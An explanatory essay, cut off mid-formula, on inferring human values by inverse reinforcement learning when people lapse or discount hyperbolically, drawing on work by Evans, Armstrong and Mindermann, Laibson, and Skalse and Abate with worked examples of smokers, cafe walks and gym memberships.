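# Inferring Values from Weak-Willed and Biased Human Behavior

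## How values are inferred from behavior, and why weakness of will is a problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent values from a record of its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for behavior that earns a high total. The inverse problem starts with the behavior and looks for the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) credits Ng and Russell with introducing the problem to machine learning in 2000, and traces a parallel tradition in econometrics that uses much the same mathematics. The approach is attractive because people can often show what they want when they cannot write it down. Nobody has a good formula for a pleasant drive, for example, but engineers used 110 million Google Maps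 trips to fit a reward function that weighs traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 percent better.

Drivers mostly take roads they are glad to have taken, but people also often put off work they care about, give in to temptation and act on false beliefs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regards the smoking as regrettable. A program could predict every time she smokes and still be wrong about what she values. The question is what an observer would have to assume to infer her values correctly.

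### States, rewards, policies and planners

Her evenings fit a simple formal model. A state is a situation she can be in, such as being at home after dinner with cigarettes in the drawer. In each state she can take certain actions, in this case smoking or abstaining, and each action leads to possible next states with certain probabilities. Her reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. Suppose that, all things considered, including the pleasure of the cigarette, she values abstaining more, so R is 1 for abstaining and 0 for smoking. Her policy specifies what she does in every state, and in this one she smokes. An observer who watched her forever would learn her whole policy but nothing more.

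*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) connects the reward function to the policy through a planner, a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy, p(R) = π. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and all of her biases. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces the observed policy is a decomposition of it. Given the smoker's reward function, a perfect planner would return "abstain", but her own planner returns "smoke".

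In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer assumes a planner p, then searches for a reward function R such that p(R) matches what the person does. If the planner is perfect, a person who smokes when she could have abstained must value smoking at least as much as abstaining. Economists call this way of interpreting behavior revealed preference. It treats choice as showing preference, so a smoker's wish to quit counts for nothing unless she acts on it. On that view, the observer has made no mistake about her. Anyone who thinks she does value quitting must assume a planner that can fail.

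### Boltzmann rationality

The usual way to let the planner fail is to add random error. Under Boltzmann rationality, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, a person picks action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. Q(s, a) is the value of the action with its later consequences included, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Take a one-off choice where abstaining has value 1 and smoking 0. At β = 0 she tosses a coin. At β = 1 she abstains 73 percent of the time, at β = 3 about 95 percent, and as β grows without limit she becomes the perfect planner again.

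The observer infers values using Bayes' rule. Each candidate reward function implies a probability for the observed actions, and the observer shifts belief toward the candidates that make those actions more likely.

Pitis shows that using the formula means assuming two conditions on how a person chooses, and that these conditions are enough to derive it when there are at least three possible actions. The first, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of which other actions are available. The second, monotonicity, is that a better action always has a higher probability than a worse one.

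The first condition has a well-known failure. Pitis imagines eleven candidate replies of equal value, ten of them paraphrases of one another, and the rule gives the ten paraphrases 91 percent of the probability. Similarly, if an observer lists ten cigarette brands as separate actions, the rule predicts that someone indifferent between smoking and abstaining will smoke on 91 percent of evenings, so a person who smokes on nine evenings in ten looks roughly indifferent. If the observer lists only "smoke" and "abstain", the same person looks keen on smoking. Economists can fix this by grouping near-duplicates before applying the rule. A weak-willed person violates the second condition, monotonicity, and regrouping the options does not fix that.

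Economists interpret the formula differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person never errs. Her reward for each action includes a temporary component, such as a mood, that she can see and the observer cannot, and she always takes the action with the highest total reward. If these components follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the observer cannot distinguish her choices from Boltzmann choices. The same formula can therefore describe a person who makes random mistakes or a person who makes none but has reasons the observer cannot see.

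### A recurring lapse is not noise

Suppose the observer considers two reward functions. In the first, abstaining is worth 1 and smoking 0; in the second, the values are swapped. With β = 1, an evening of smoking has probability 0.27 under the first and 0.73 under the second, so each evening she smokes multiplies the odds that she values smoking by about 2.7. The table compares two observers, one who starts undecided and one who starts out 99 percent sure that she values quitting.

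| Evenings observed, all with smoking | Belief that she values smoking, starting at 50% | Belief that she values smoking, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Ten evenings are enough to overturn near-certainty in the truth, and further evenings only make it worse.

If the smoker valued quitting and her lapses were random, as in a Boltzmann model with β = 1, she would smoke on about 27 evenings in a hundred and abstain on the other 73. Because abstentions would outnumber lapses, an observer with a long record would correctly infer that she values quitting. The method depends on errors being in the minority and canceling out, so it fails when she lapses every evening.

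If a woman values quitting but smokes every night, assuming a lower β only slows the observer's drift toward the wrong conclusion that she prefers to smoke. With two options and β at or above zero, a Boltzmann chooser takes the better one at least half the time. If she prefers quitting, the probability that she smokes ten nights in a row is therefore at most 1 in 1,024, whereas a firm preference for smoking gives the same record a probability close to 1.

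Simulations support this, at least for biases that researchers program in. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared observers who left β at 1 with observers who first fitted it to the simulated person. Fitting β helped somewhat overall, but when the simulated people had an optimism bias, both kinds of observer did about equally well, and regret (the value lost, by the true reward function, from not following the best policy) grew with the strength of the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming Boltzmann errors instead of the correct kind of irrationality greatly harmed inference, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving environment.

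Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace the problem to the standard model's assumption that, given the state, what a person did yesterday has no bearing on what she will do today. Their example is a commuter with three routes to work who takes route A four days in a row although route B is better. If the observer already knows the commuter's reward function and may not revise it, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for day five with high confidence. People are more consistent than that because of bias, muscle memory, or limited time to think. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the exponential rule to whole policies, so that four days on route A make a fifth likely.

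In that case the reward is known and the task is to predict behavior, whereas the smoker's reward has to be inferred. An observer who cannot attribute her repeated smoking to a stable habit will attribute it to her values. Modeling her as choosing among policies would let the observer recognize the habit, but her smoking would still count as evidence that she values it, because, as Laidlaw and Dragan say, both models assume that the person is near-optimal with high probability.

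The same difficulty arises outside addiction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, but the student could also have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming that the student's mistakes are random doesn't favor either explanation. Human readers prefer the first because they know that people tend to underestimate how long things take.

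Structured knowledge of that kind can also reverse the inferred preference. Evans and colleagues simulated a diner who chose a donut shop in two episodes out of three and a vegetarian cafe in one. Their model, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe. A model without that allowance inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise. A probability of 0.59 is far from conclusive, but it favors the cafe even though the diner chose the donut shop more often.

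### Two ideas of weakness of will

Philosophers disagree about what kind of failure the smoker exhibits. On the traditional view, which Donald Davidson stated in 1970, a person is weak-willed (or "incontinent", or "akratic") when she intentionally does one thing while believing that she could do another and judging that the alternative would be better, all things considered. According to *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007), Richard Holton argued in 1999 that the central cases are those in which a person fails to act on an intention she should have held to. He means resolutions, which are intentions formed to defeat a later inclination. The review *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his mature definition of weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat.

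A person can be weak-willed by Davidson's account but not by Holton's, or the reverse. A smoker who thinks each cigarette is a mistake but has never resolved to quit is weak-willed only by Davidson's account. Another smoker resolves on Monday to quit, but on Tuesday evening she persuades herself that one more cigarette is for the best and lights up. She is weak-willed only by Holton's account, because she acted on her judgment at the time but dropped her resolution too easily. *What in the world is weakness of will?* accepts that the two failures usually occur together, and calls it rash of Holton to claim further that only his account matches the ordinary notion.

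The first idea matters more for inferring values, because the reward function is supposed to represent the person's judgment of what is best. In the formal framework, a weak-willed person therefore has a planner that returns an action she ranks below another she could have taken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson seems to have held that such action must be free and uncompelled, and whether a heavily addicted smoker meets that condition is open to dispute. The record of her evenings will not settle this. It also will not distinguish the two smokers in the last paragraph, because a policy lists actions but not judgments or resolutions.

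### What even a rational agent leaves open

Some ambiguity would remain even if people never lapsed. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Under the Boltzmann rule, the scale of the rewards also affects how often a person errs, but Pitis points out that choices reveal only the product of β and that scale. Someone who abstains on 88 percent of evenings may prefer abstaining by 2 units with β = 1, or by 1 unit with β = 2. So even when errors are pure noise, an observer cannot separate how much she cares from how reliably she acts on it.

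Reward shaping is a subtler case. Choose any function h that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that may come next, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. Let h be 5 when the smoker is calm and 0 when she has a craving. The new reward function credits her for moving into calm and charges her for already being there. Along any course of action the credits and charges cancel, apart from one term that depends on where she started. Every plan from a given starting point shifts by the same amount, so the best plan is the same, and r and r′ fit her behavior equally well although r′ seems to show a special fondness for calm.

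The reward functions r and r′ could predict different behavior if circumstances changed, for example if a nicotine patch altered how smoking leads to craving. An adviser relying on the wrong one could then give her bad advice. Rawat and Rust describe two remedies. One is to observe the same person in two environments that work differently enough, which can identify the reward function up to a constant. The other is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is already known. They call this assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards that still fit the behavior perfectly.

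They also give an extreme example of such a fit, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For someone who smokes on nine evenings in ten, smoking gets a reward of −0.11 and abstaining gets −2.30, and the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 then reproduces her behavior exactly. This method would fit anyone's behavior equally well, whatever they valued, because the "reward" only restates the habit.

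Observing a rational agent in enough environments removes the ambiguities that matter about its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann identify another kind of ambiguity that more observation may not remove, which arises when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. They prove that a policy alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward function. An observer therefore has to assume a specific account of how people depart from rationality. For temptation, the best-known candidate is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's appeal rises steeply as it becomes imminent.

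## Inferring preferences from people who discount hyperbolically

In the simplest version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Waiting one day halves the value, but waiting 31 days instead of 30 barely changes it, because the fraction only falls from 1/31 to 1/32. Evans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later.

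| Offer | Discounted value of the $100 | Discounted value of the $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 55 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |

A person who follows this rule plans today to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day arrives she takes the $100. Her preference actually switches well before then. When the $100 is nine days away and the $110 is ten, each is worth 10 to her, and from then on the $100 is ahead. (The dollars stand for enjoyment on the day she receives them, since someone who can save or borrow need not spend money when it arrives.)

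Impatience alone does not produce a reversal. Suppose another person discounts exponentially, so that each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. To her, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so she takes the $100 today. She would make the same choice thirty days in advance, because the extra delay reduces the value of both offers by the same proportion, and she keeps to that plan when the day comes.

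The hyperbolic discounter's reward function always assigns 110 to one offer and 100 to the other. The discounting is part of her planner, so the model counts taking the $100 as a lapse. This follows from Evans and colleagues' decision to treat a person's undiscounted values as her preferences. Nothing in the two choices makes her patient view more authoritative than her impatient one.

People differ in how steeply they discount, so the general formula is 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means a steeper curve. With k below 0.1, a person always waits for the $110. With k = 1, she switches nine days ahead, and she never switches more than ten days ahead, however large k is. Whether she gives in to temptation therefore depends on both k and the sizes of the rewards, which makes it hard to infer either from her choices.

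Economists often use a simpler curve, called quasi-hyperbolic. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson gives rewards now, one period ahead, two periods ahead and so on the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting, and β further reduces the value of every reward that is not immediate. (This β is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann rule.) Laibson took the formula from Phelps and Pollak, who had used it in 1968 to model altruism between generations, and applied it to conflict within one person. He illustrates the curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. If each period is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth about $65 today, so the person takes $100 today instead. When the $100 is 30 days away and the $110 is 31 days away, they are worth about $44 and $48, so she prefers to wait.

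The switch comes at different times on the two curves. On Laibson's curve, the person still prefers the $110 when the $100 is only one day away, and switches to the $100 on the day it is available. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 switches more than a week earlier. Laibson chose his curve because it approximates the hyperbola's important feature, steep discounting in the short run and shallow discounting in the long run, while keeping the mathematics manageable.

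### What a person expects of her later self

A discount curve does not settle how someone plans, because a plan with several steps includes a guess about what she will do at the later ones. Evans and colleagues start with an agent who does not discount at all:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α EU(a; s))

EU(a; s) = U(s, a) + E[EU(a′; s′)]

The first line is the Boltzmann rule again, with C(a; s) as the probability of taking action a in state s and α in place of β. In the second line, U is the reward function, which Evans and colleagues call utility. The expected utility of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected utility of the next action a′, taken in the next state s′, with E averaging over the possible values of a′ and s′. The definition is recursive, so the expected utility of each action depends on the action the agent expects to take after it, and so on until the episode ends.

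To add hyperbolic discounting, they give both functions a delay d, which counts how many steps ahead the agent is looking:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

When the agent actually acts, d is 0. When she imagines acting five steps from now, d is 5, and she discounts the rewards at that point accordingly. The remaining question is how she predicts the imagined action a′, and here one term separates two kinds of agent:

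- a naive agent draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1);
- a sophisticated agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0).

The naive agent predicts her later choice using the discounting she applies to it now, while the sophisticated agent uses the discounting she will apply when she makes the choice. Since every real choice is made at d = 0, only the sophisticated agent predicts her own choices correctly.

### Two walks to the Vegetarian Cafe

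Evans and colleagues show the difference on a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Alice and Beth have similar preferences, and both value the cafe more than donuts. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, but it takes her near D2, where she stops and eats a donut. Beth is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids D2 and reaches the cafe.

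We can check the two walks with invented numbers. Suppose a donut is worth 10, a meal at the cafe is worth 18, k is 1, and there is no noise. From the start, D1 is five steps away and D2 is six. The cafe is eight steps away by the short route and nine by a longer route that avoids both donut stores. The short route has a turn after five steps, where D2 is one step away and the cafe is three.

| Destination | Value seen from the start | Value seen from the turn |
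|---|---|---|
| Donut Store D1 | 10/6 = 1.67 | – |
| Donut Store D2 | 10/7 = 1.43 | 10/2 = 5.0 |
| Cafe by the short route | 18/9 = 2.0 | 18/4 = 4.5 |
| Cafe by the longer route | 18/10 = 1.8 | – |

At the start, Alice ranks going to the cafe by the short route highest. This ranking depends on what she predicts she will do at the turn. She uses C(turn, 5), which gives the cafe a value of 2.0 and D2 a value of 1.43, so she expects to walk on. When she reaches the turn, the cafe's value is 4.5 and the donut's is 5.0, and she eats the donut. Her walk makes little sense on any ordinary view of what she wants, because she should have kept going if she wanted the cafe and gone to D1, which was closer, if she wanted a donut.

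Beth predicts her choice at the turn with C(turn, 0), so she knows that the short route would end at D2. That route is worth 1.43 to her and the longer one 1.8, so she takes the longer one. If the longer route did not exist, she would go straight to D1 for 1.67, since she would end up with a donut anyway. If the cafe were worth 22, she could safely take the short route, because the cafe would be worth 5.5 at the turn and she would resist the donut. Evans and colleagues describe both variations.

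Beth has no more self-control than Alice, and she would also eat the donut if she were at the turn. The two differ only in what they expect of themselves, but an observer who counts meals sees Alice eating donuts and Beth eating vegetables.

Beth also accepts an extra step to keep an option out of reach. Laibson studies the same motive in saving. The consumer in his model foresees her own lapses and can put money into an asset that she must start selling one period before she receives the cash, so she cannot spend that money on a sudden temptation. According to Laibson, only people with inconsistent preferences choose to commit themselves in this way. If an observer could be sure that someone had given something up to commit herself, that would therefore be good evidence that she disagrees with her own later choices. Laibson reports that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets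 that American households held at the end of 1994 was illiquid, but he notes that people may hold such assets for other reasons, including high returns.

Real people probably fall between Alice and Beth. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, model a person who is partly aware of her self-control problem. She may pass up an attractive task because she plans to do a more attractive one, which she then never completes, so offering her a better option can result in her doing neither. The model of Evans and colleagues has no partly aware type, so an observer using it would have to classify her as one of the two extremes or treat some of her behavior as noise.

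### Working backward from the walk

An observer sees only the walk. Evans and colleagues describe each possible walker by five things: her beliefs p(s) about the state of the world, her reward function U, her type Y, her discount rate k and her noise parameter α. Her type says whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. Together these make up a package θ, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each package after a sequence of actions:

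P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ).

The first factor on the right comes from running the planning equations forward. The second is the observer's prior belief. Evans and colleagues give each component an independent uniform distribution over a limited range, then compute the answer on a grid of possible values. They write each agent as a short program in the language WebPPL, so changing the assumed bias means changing a few lines.

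Assuming that Alice knows which restaurants are open and that the two donut stores are identical, the calculation leaves two main explanations for her walk. Either her choices are extremely noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, because otherwise she would not have set out for it. But she cannot value it too much more, or she would have resisted the donut at the turn.

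The invented map shows how little this fixes. Keep the donut at 10 and ask which cafe values would produce each walk, still without noise:

| Discount rate k | Cafe values that produce Alice's walk | Cafe values that produce Beth's walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.0 to 13.3 | none |
| 0.5 | 14.3 to 16.7 | 15.7 to 16.7 |
| 1 | 15.0 to 20.0 | 16.7 to 20.0 |
| 2 | 15.5 to 23.3 | 17.3 to 23.3 |

A cafe value of 16 fits Alice if k is 0.5 or 1, but a value of 22 fits her only if she discounts more steeply. The observer learns how the cafe's value and the discount rate constrain each other, but not what either one is. Rescaling the rewards changes nothing here either, so this constraint involves only the ratios between rewards. Evans and colleagues find a similar pattern in their calculation for Beth. A low cafe value explains her walk poorly at any discount rate, and a very high value works only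 if k is also high, since otherwise she could have walked past D2 without risk of giving in.

Still, the cafe ranks above the donut in every filled cell of the table. An observer who is confident that Alice is naive, or that Beth is sophisticated, can recover the order of their preferences without knowing the amounts. That would be enough to recommend a restaurant, but not to say how long a detour the cafe is worth.

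The actual model is more flexible because it gives each restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later. It can represent food that is pleasant at first and regrettable afterward, and it makes donuts especially tempting from nearby. It also leaves more quantities to infer from one walk.

Beliefs add another trade-off. Suppose the Noodle Shop is closed and the observer does not know whether Beth knows it. She may have taken the longer route to get noodles, then walked on to the cafe, disappointed. If she was confident that the shop was open, her walk is most plausible when she likes noodles a great deal. If she did not think it was open, the walk is equally plausible whatever she thinks of noodles, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. The same detour can come from self-knowledge or from ignorance, and models of false belief generally have to deal with this kind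 of ambiguity.

### Leaving work to the last day

Procrastination offers a cleaner comparison between an observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting and one who does not. In slides about this research, Evans and colleagues consider a person who can promise to comment on a friend's paper. The work takes a tedious day, and each day she leaves the promise open makes her slightly worse off. Once she does the work, she gets a benefit for every day left before the friend submits. She makes the promise on the first day and then does nothing for the remaining seven.

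An optimal planner would not deliberately promise to help and then fail to do it, because never promising would have been better. An observer who assumes optimal planning must conclude that she cares little about helping and that her choices are very noisy. An observer who allows for naive discounting infers that she cares somewhat more. Both estimates are too low, because a person who never does the work looks much like a person who does not care.

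Things go better if she eventually does it. Evans and Stuhlmüller, with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, work through that case in an online tutorial, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. Their agent has a task due in ten days. The work has a utility of -1, each day of delay reduces the reward by 0.1, and the reward arrives one step after the work.

With a reward of 4 and k = 2, both among the values that the tutorial's observer considers, doing the work today is worth 4/3 − 1, or about 0.33. Doing it tomorrow looks better, at 3.9/5 − 1/3, or about 0.45, because a day's delay shrinks the cost more than the reward. So the naive agent waits, expecting to work tomorrow. The next day she faces a very similar comparison and waits again. After eight days, she can't postpone the work any longer. The reward has fallen to 3.2 and the work is worth about 0.07, which is still slightly better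 than not doing it, so she does it.

The tutorial compares two observers who update their opinions daily. The first assumes optimal planning, so it treats every day of waiting as evidence that the reward is too small to justify the work, just as every cigarette counted as evidence that the smoker values smoking. With two days left, this observer assigns a probability of only 0.005 to the agent doing the work at the last minute. The second observer allows for naive discounting and assigns about 0.2, which is still low because the agent might be an optimal planner who does not care about the reward, or might discount too steeply to start even then.

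When the agent does the work on the final day, the first observer has to revise its estimates drastically, concluding that the reward was large after all and that the agent must be extremely noisy to have passed it up so many times. The second observer raises its estimate of the reward and hardly changes its estimate of the noise. This is surely the more sensible reaction, because a student who hands in every essay an hour before the deadline is not behaving randomly.

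In each of the successful cases, the behavior contains some evidence of the preference that loses. Alice sets out toward the cafe, Beth takes a detour, and the procrastinator finally does the work. A smoker who lights up every evening and does nothing else provides no such evidence, so modeling her as a hyperbolic discounter does little to help an observer infer her preferences. The tutorial mentions that people who keep smoking also use patches and throw their cigarettes away. Those actions would help, but the observer has to record them as well as the smoking.

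The tutorial also considers whether such a smoker might lapse because he briefly and falsely believes a cigarette is a good idea, then regret it. In a Bayesian model, however, his beliefs change only when he observes something, and a craving changes what he wants without giving him new evidence about the world. This is a reason to attribute the lapse to his planner rather than his beliefs, at least if he already knows the health risks well.

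### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues wanted to know whether people reason about Alice and Beth in the way the model does. They ran three experiments.

The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups, one that saw Alice's walk and one that saw Beth's. Before the walk, participants saw two earlier episodes that suggested the walker preferred the cafe, and they knew that she had accurate information. They then rated four explanations of the walk from 1 to 3. The explanations for Alice were that the donuts tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the cafe was too far. The explanations for Beth were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she liked the walk, and that she wanted to try the noodles. On average, participants rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

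This is good evidence that people find temptation a natural explanation. It is weaker evidence about inferring values, because participants had already learned from the earlier episodes what the walker preferred, and had to explain a departure from that preference. The observer of the smoker has the harder job of finding out what the smoker prefers.

In the second experiment, participants no longer saw earlier episodes or were told that the walker was well informed. Thirty-one people saw a version of Alice's walk and 40 saw a version of Beth's. The two donut stores could now differ in quality, and the Noodle Shop on Beth's map was closed. Participants wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and other. One participant wrote of Alice's walk that "the temptation was too much to fight". But explanations based on false beliefs (perhaps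 the walker did not know that D1 was open) or simple preferences (perhaps the walker liked the donuts at D2 more) did better overall than those based on temptation.

The model gave the same general result, and the table of cafe values helps show why. A naive walker takes Alice's route only if the cafe's value falls within a fairly narrow range, while many combinations of values produce that route if she prefers D2's donuts to D1's. Bayes' rule favors the explanation that would produce the walk under more of the possible values, so the temptation explanation is at a disadvantage when there is only one walk to explain. People also seem reluctant to diagnose weakness of will from a single lapse, and it seems reasonable to use that reluctance as a standard for judging an observer.

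Evans and colleagues report that the model's three highest-scoring explanations matched the participants' for both walks. This is a weak test because the researchers' coding had only three substantive categories, plus "other", so a match on the top three mostly means that the categories covered what people wrote.

The third experiment tested preference inference most directly. Fifty participants saw the three episodes given to the model, in which the walker went to the donut chain twice and to the cafe once. The cafe visit was Beth's detour from the earlier experiments. The model had inferred a preference for the cafe with probability 0.59 (±0.05), and 54 percent of the participants chose the cafe when asked which restaurant the walker preferred.

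Both numbers are close to even. If the observer initially thought the walker was equally likely to prefer either restaurant, a probability of 0.59 means that three episodes moved the odds from 1 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. The probability is higher when the observer's prior gives less weight to very noisy walkers, because the main rival explanation is that the walker prefers donuts and ended up at the cafe by chance.

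The human result is less certain than Evans and colleagues report. They give the 54 percent a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, but with 50 participants that is only about one standard error. A 95 percent interval would be roughly twice as wide, from about 40 to 68 percent. The 54 percent represents 27 of 50 people, and if everyone had tossed a coin, 27 or more would have chosen the cafe about a third of the time.

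The experiment is evidence against the simple theory that people assume a person values most whatever she chooses most often. If people assumed this, nearly all of them should have answered donuts, but only about half did. The experiment cannot show that the rest were reasoning about temptation, since guessing would have produced much the same split.

The closeness of 54% and 59% is also not very informative, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of belief. If every participant had been 59% confident that the walker preferred the cafe, and had given the more likely answer, all 50 would have chosen the cafe. The two numbers should match only if people answer in proportion to their confidence, or if they differ from one another in just the right way.

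A larger sample could settle what people infer about Alice and Beth, but not whether those inferences are right. Alice and Beth are fictional, so they have no preferences beyond those their inventors stipulated. Evans and colleagues defend human judgment as a standard because people are expert at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings. That seems fair for choices between restaurants, but people's judgments about smokers and procrastinators are surely less reliable, and a model can match human judgments by making the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for further work.

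The obvious test is to compare predictions. The two observers give probabilities that differ by a factor of 40 for the procrastinator doing the work on the last day, and data from real deadlines could show which observer is better calibrated. Good predictions would support the hyperbolic planner over the optimal one, but they would not by themselves show that its reward function is right, because different combinations of rewards and discount rates can predict the same walk.

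Evans and colleagues' other priority is more realistic settings. Their maps have a handful of restaurants, and checking every combination of values on a grid becomes impractical as the number of places, beliefs and rewards grows. They also built the episodes around the paths that naive and sophisticated planners would take, whereas a record of someone's real lunches would include days when she was late, met a friend or had no cash. More maps and more varied choices would at least narrow the ranges of values and discount rates that fit the observed choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines mathematically whether unlimited data would narrow them to a single answer.

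## What hyperbolic behavior leaves undetermined

Even an observer who had unlimited data and knew exactly how steeply a person discounts could not single out one set of values. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove this for a wide range of situations in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They also prove that the reward functions consistent with the data can imply different conclusions about what the person should do. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what she values, but hardly to someone who only wants to imitate her, since a wrong reward function can still produce the right behavior.

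### The gym membership

In their example, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterward 30. Going home has a reward of 0, whether before or after joining. Each event takes one step, and she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the rewards at successive steps have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

Before she joins, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. Once she has joined, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so carrying on is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. A naive agent therefore joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, who ranks the possible plans once, at the start, and keeps to that ranking, so she joins and exercises.

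The resolute agent has the same discount curve as the other two but never lapses. Hyperbolic discounting therefore produces lapses only in someone who reconsiders as she goes along, and doesn't amount to weakness of will by itself. Under exponential discounting, the three agents would behave identically.

A resolute agent must remember when the episode began. Suppose she can take a reward of 2 now or a reward of 3 one step later. If the episode begins with this choice, she takes the 2, since the 3 is worth only 3/2 to her. If the episode began two steps earlier, the rewards have weights of 1/3 and 1/4, which make them worth 2/3 and 3/4, so she waits for the 3. An observer who recorded the situation but not the time would see her choose differently in the same situation.

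To allow for random errors, Skalse and Abate apply the Boltzmann rule to each agent. The naive agent's score for an action is

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + max V₁(s′)],

where V₁ is the value of what follows, discounted as though one step had already passed, and the maximum is over all the plans she could make from s′. The sophisticated agent replaces the maximum with the value of what she will actually prefer to do. In both cases she forecasts a later self who makes no random errors, whereas the agents in Evans and colleagues' model expect their later choices to be noisy. (As printed, the corresponding formula for the resolute agent leaves the immediate reward undiscounted, which would send her home from the gym. Giving that reward its proper weight, 1/2 in this case, corrects it.)

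### Four reward functions with the same behavior

The gym example is simple enough to show what the observer cannot find out. Suppose he knows that the person is naive, that k = 1, and that going home is worth 0, and he can watch her make both decisions as many times as he likes. From how often she chooses each option, he learns that joining scores 1 more than going home and that, once she has joined, exercising scores 1 less than not exercising. With β = 1, for example, she joins 73 percent of the time and then exercises on 27 percent of her visits.

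The first row of this table has the true rewards. The other three are calculated to produce the same two scores.

| Enjoying the benefits | Exercising | Buying | Best plan without discounting | Best plan seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −16 | −1 | join and exercise | join and exercise |
| 12 | −7 | 0.5 | join and exercise | join and exercise |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | join and exercise | join, then go home |
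| 0 | −1 | 1 | join, then go home | join, then go home |

All four people behave identically at every level of noise. The first badly wants the benefits of exercise and keeps failing to get them. The last likes having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it, so she is already doing what suits her. An adviser who mistook the first person for the last would leave the first person alone, and she would end up with −1 by her own undiscounted rewards when she could have had 13, a regret of 14.

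A sophisticated person's rewards are no easier to infer. If her true rewards are those in the first row, she usually goes straight home. Someone who would dislike the membership and the exercise by 1 unit each and expects no benefit has exactly the same scores, and so behaves the same way. The observer therefore cannot tell whether a person goes home to avoid wasting money or because she has no use for a gym.

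The ambiguity arises because the rate at which the member trades effort against benefit depends on when she evaluates them. When she is deciding whether to exercise, a unit of benefit counts half as much as a unit of effort. From her choice there, the observer can learn only about the total, −16 + 30/2, which would be the same if the benefit were 2 units smaller and the effort 1 unit less unpleasant. Seen from the start, however, a unit of benefit counts two-thirds as much as a unit of effort, and without discounting it counts just as much. A swap that changes nothing at the gym door therefore changes the value of the whole plan. The observer can then adjust the reward for buying so that she is as likely to join as before. An exponential discounter with a known discount factor uses the same rate whenever she evaluates the plan, so such a swap would not change her best plan, which is why the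 reward shaping described earlier does no harm with a rational agent.

### What the theorems cover

Skalse and Abate show that this is the general pattern. For naive and sophisticated agents with Boltzmann noise, two reward functions produce the same behavior exactly when their scores satisfy

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

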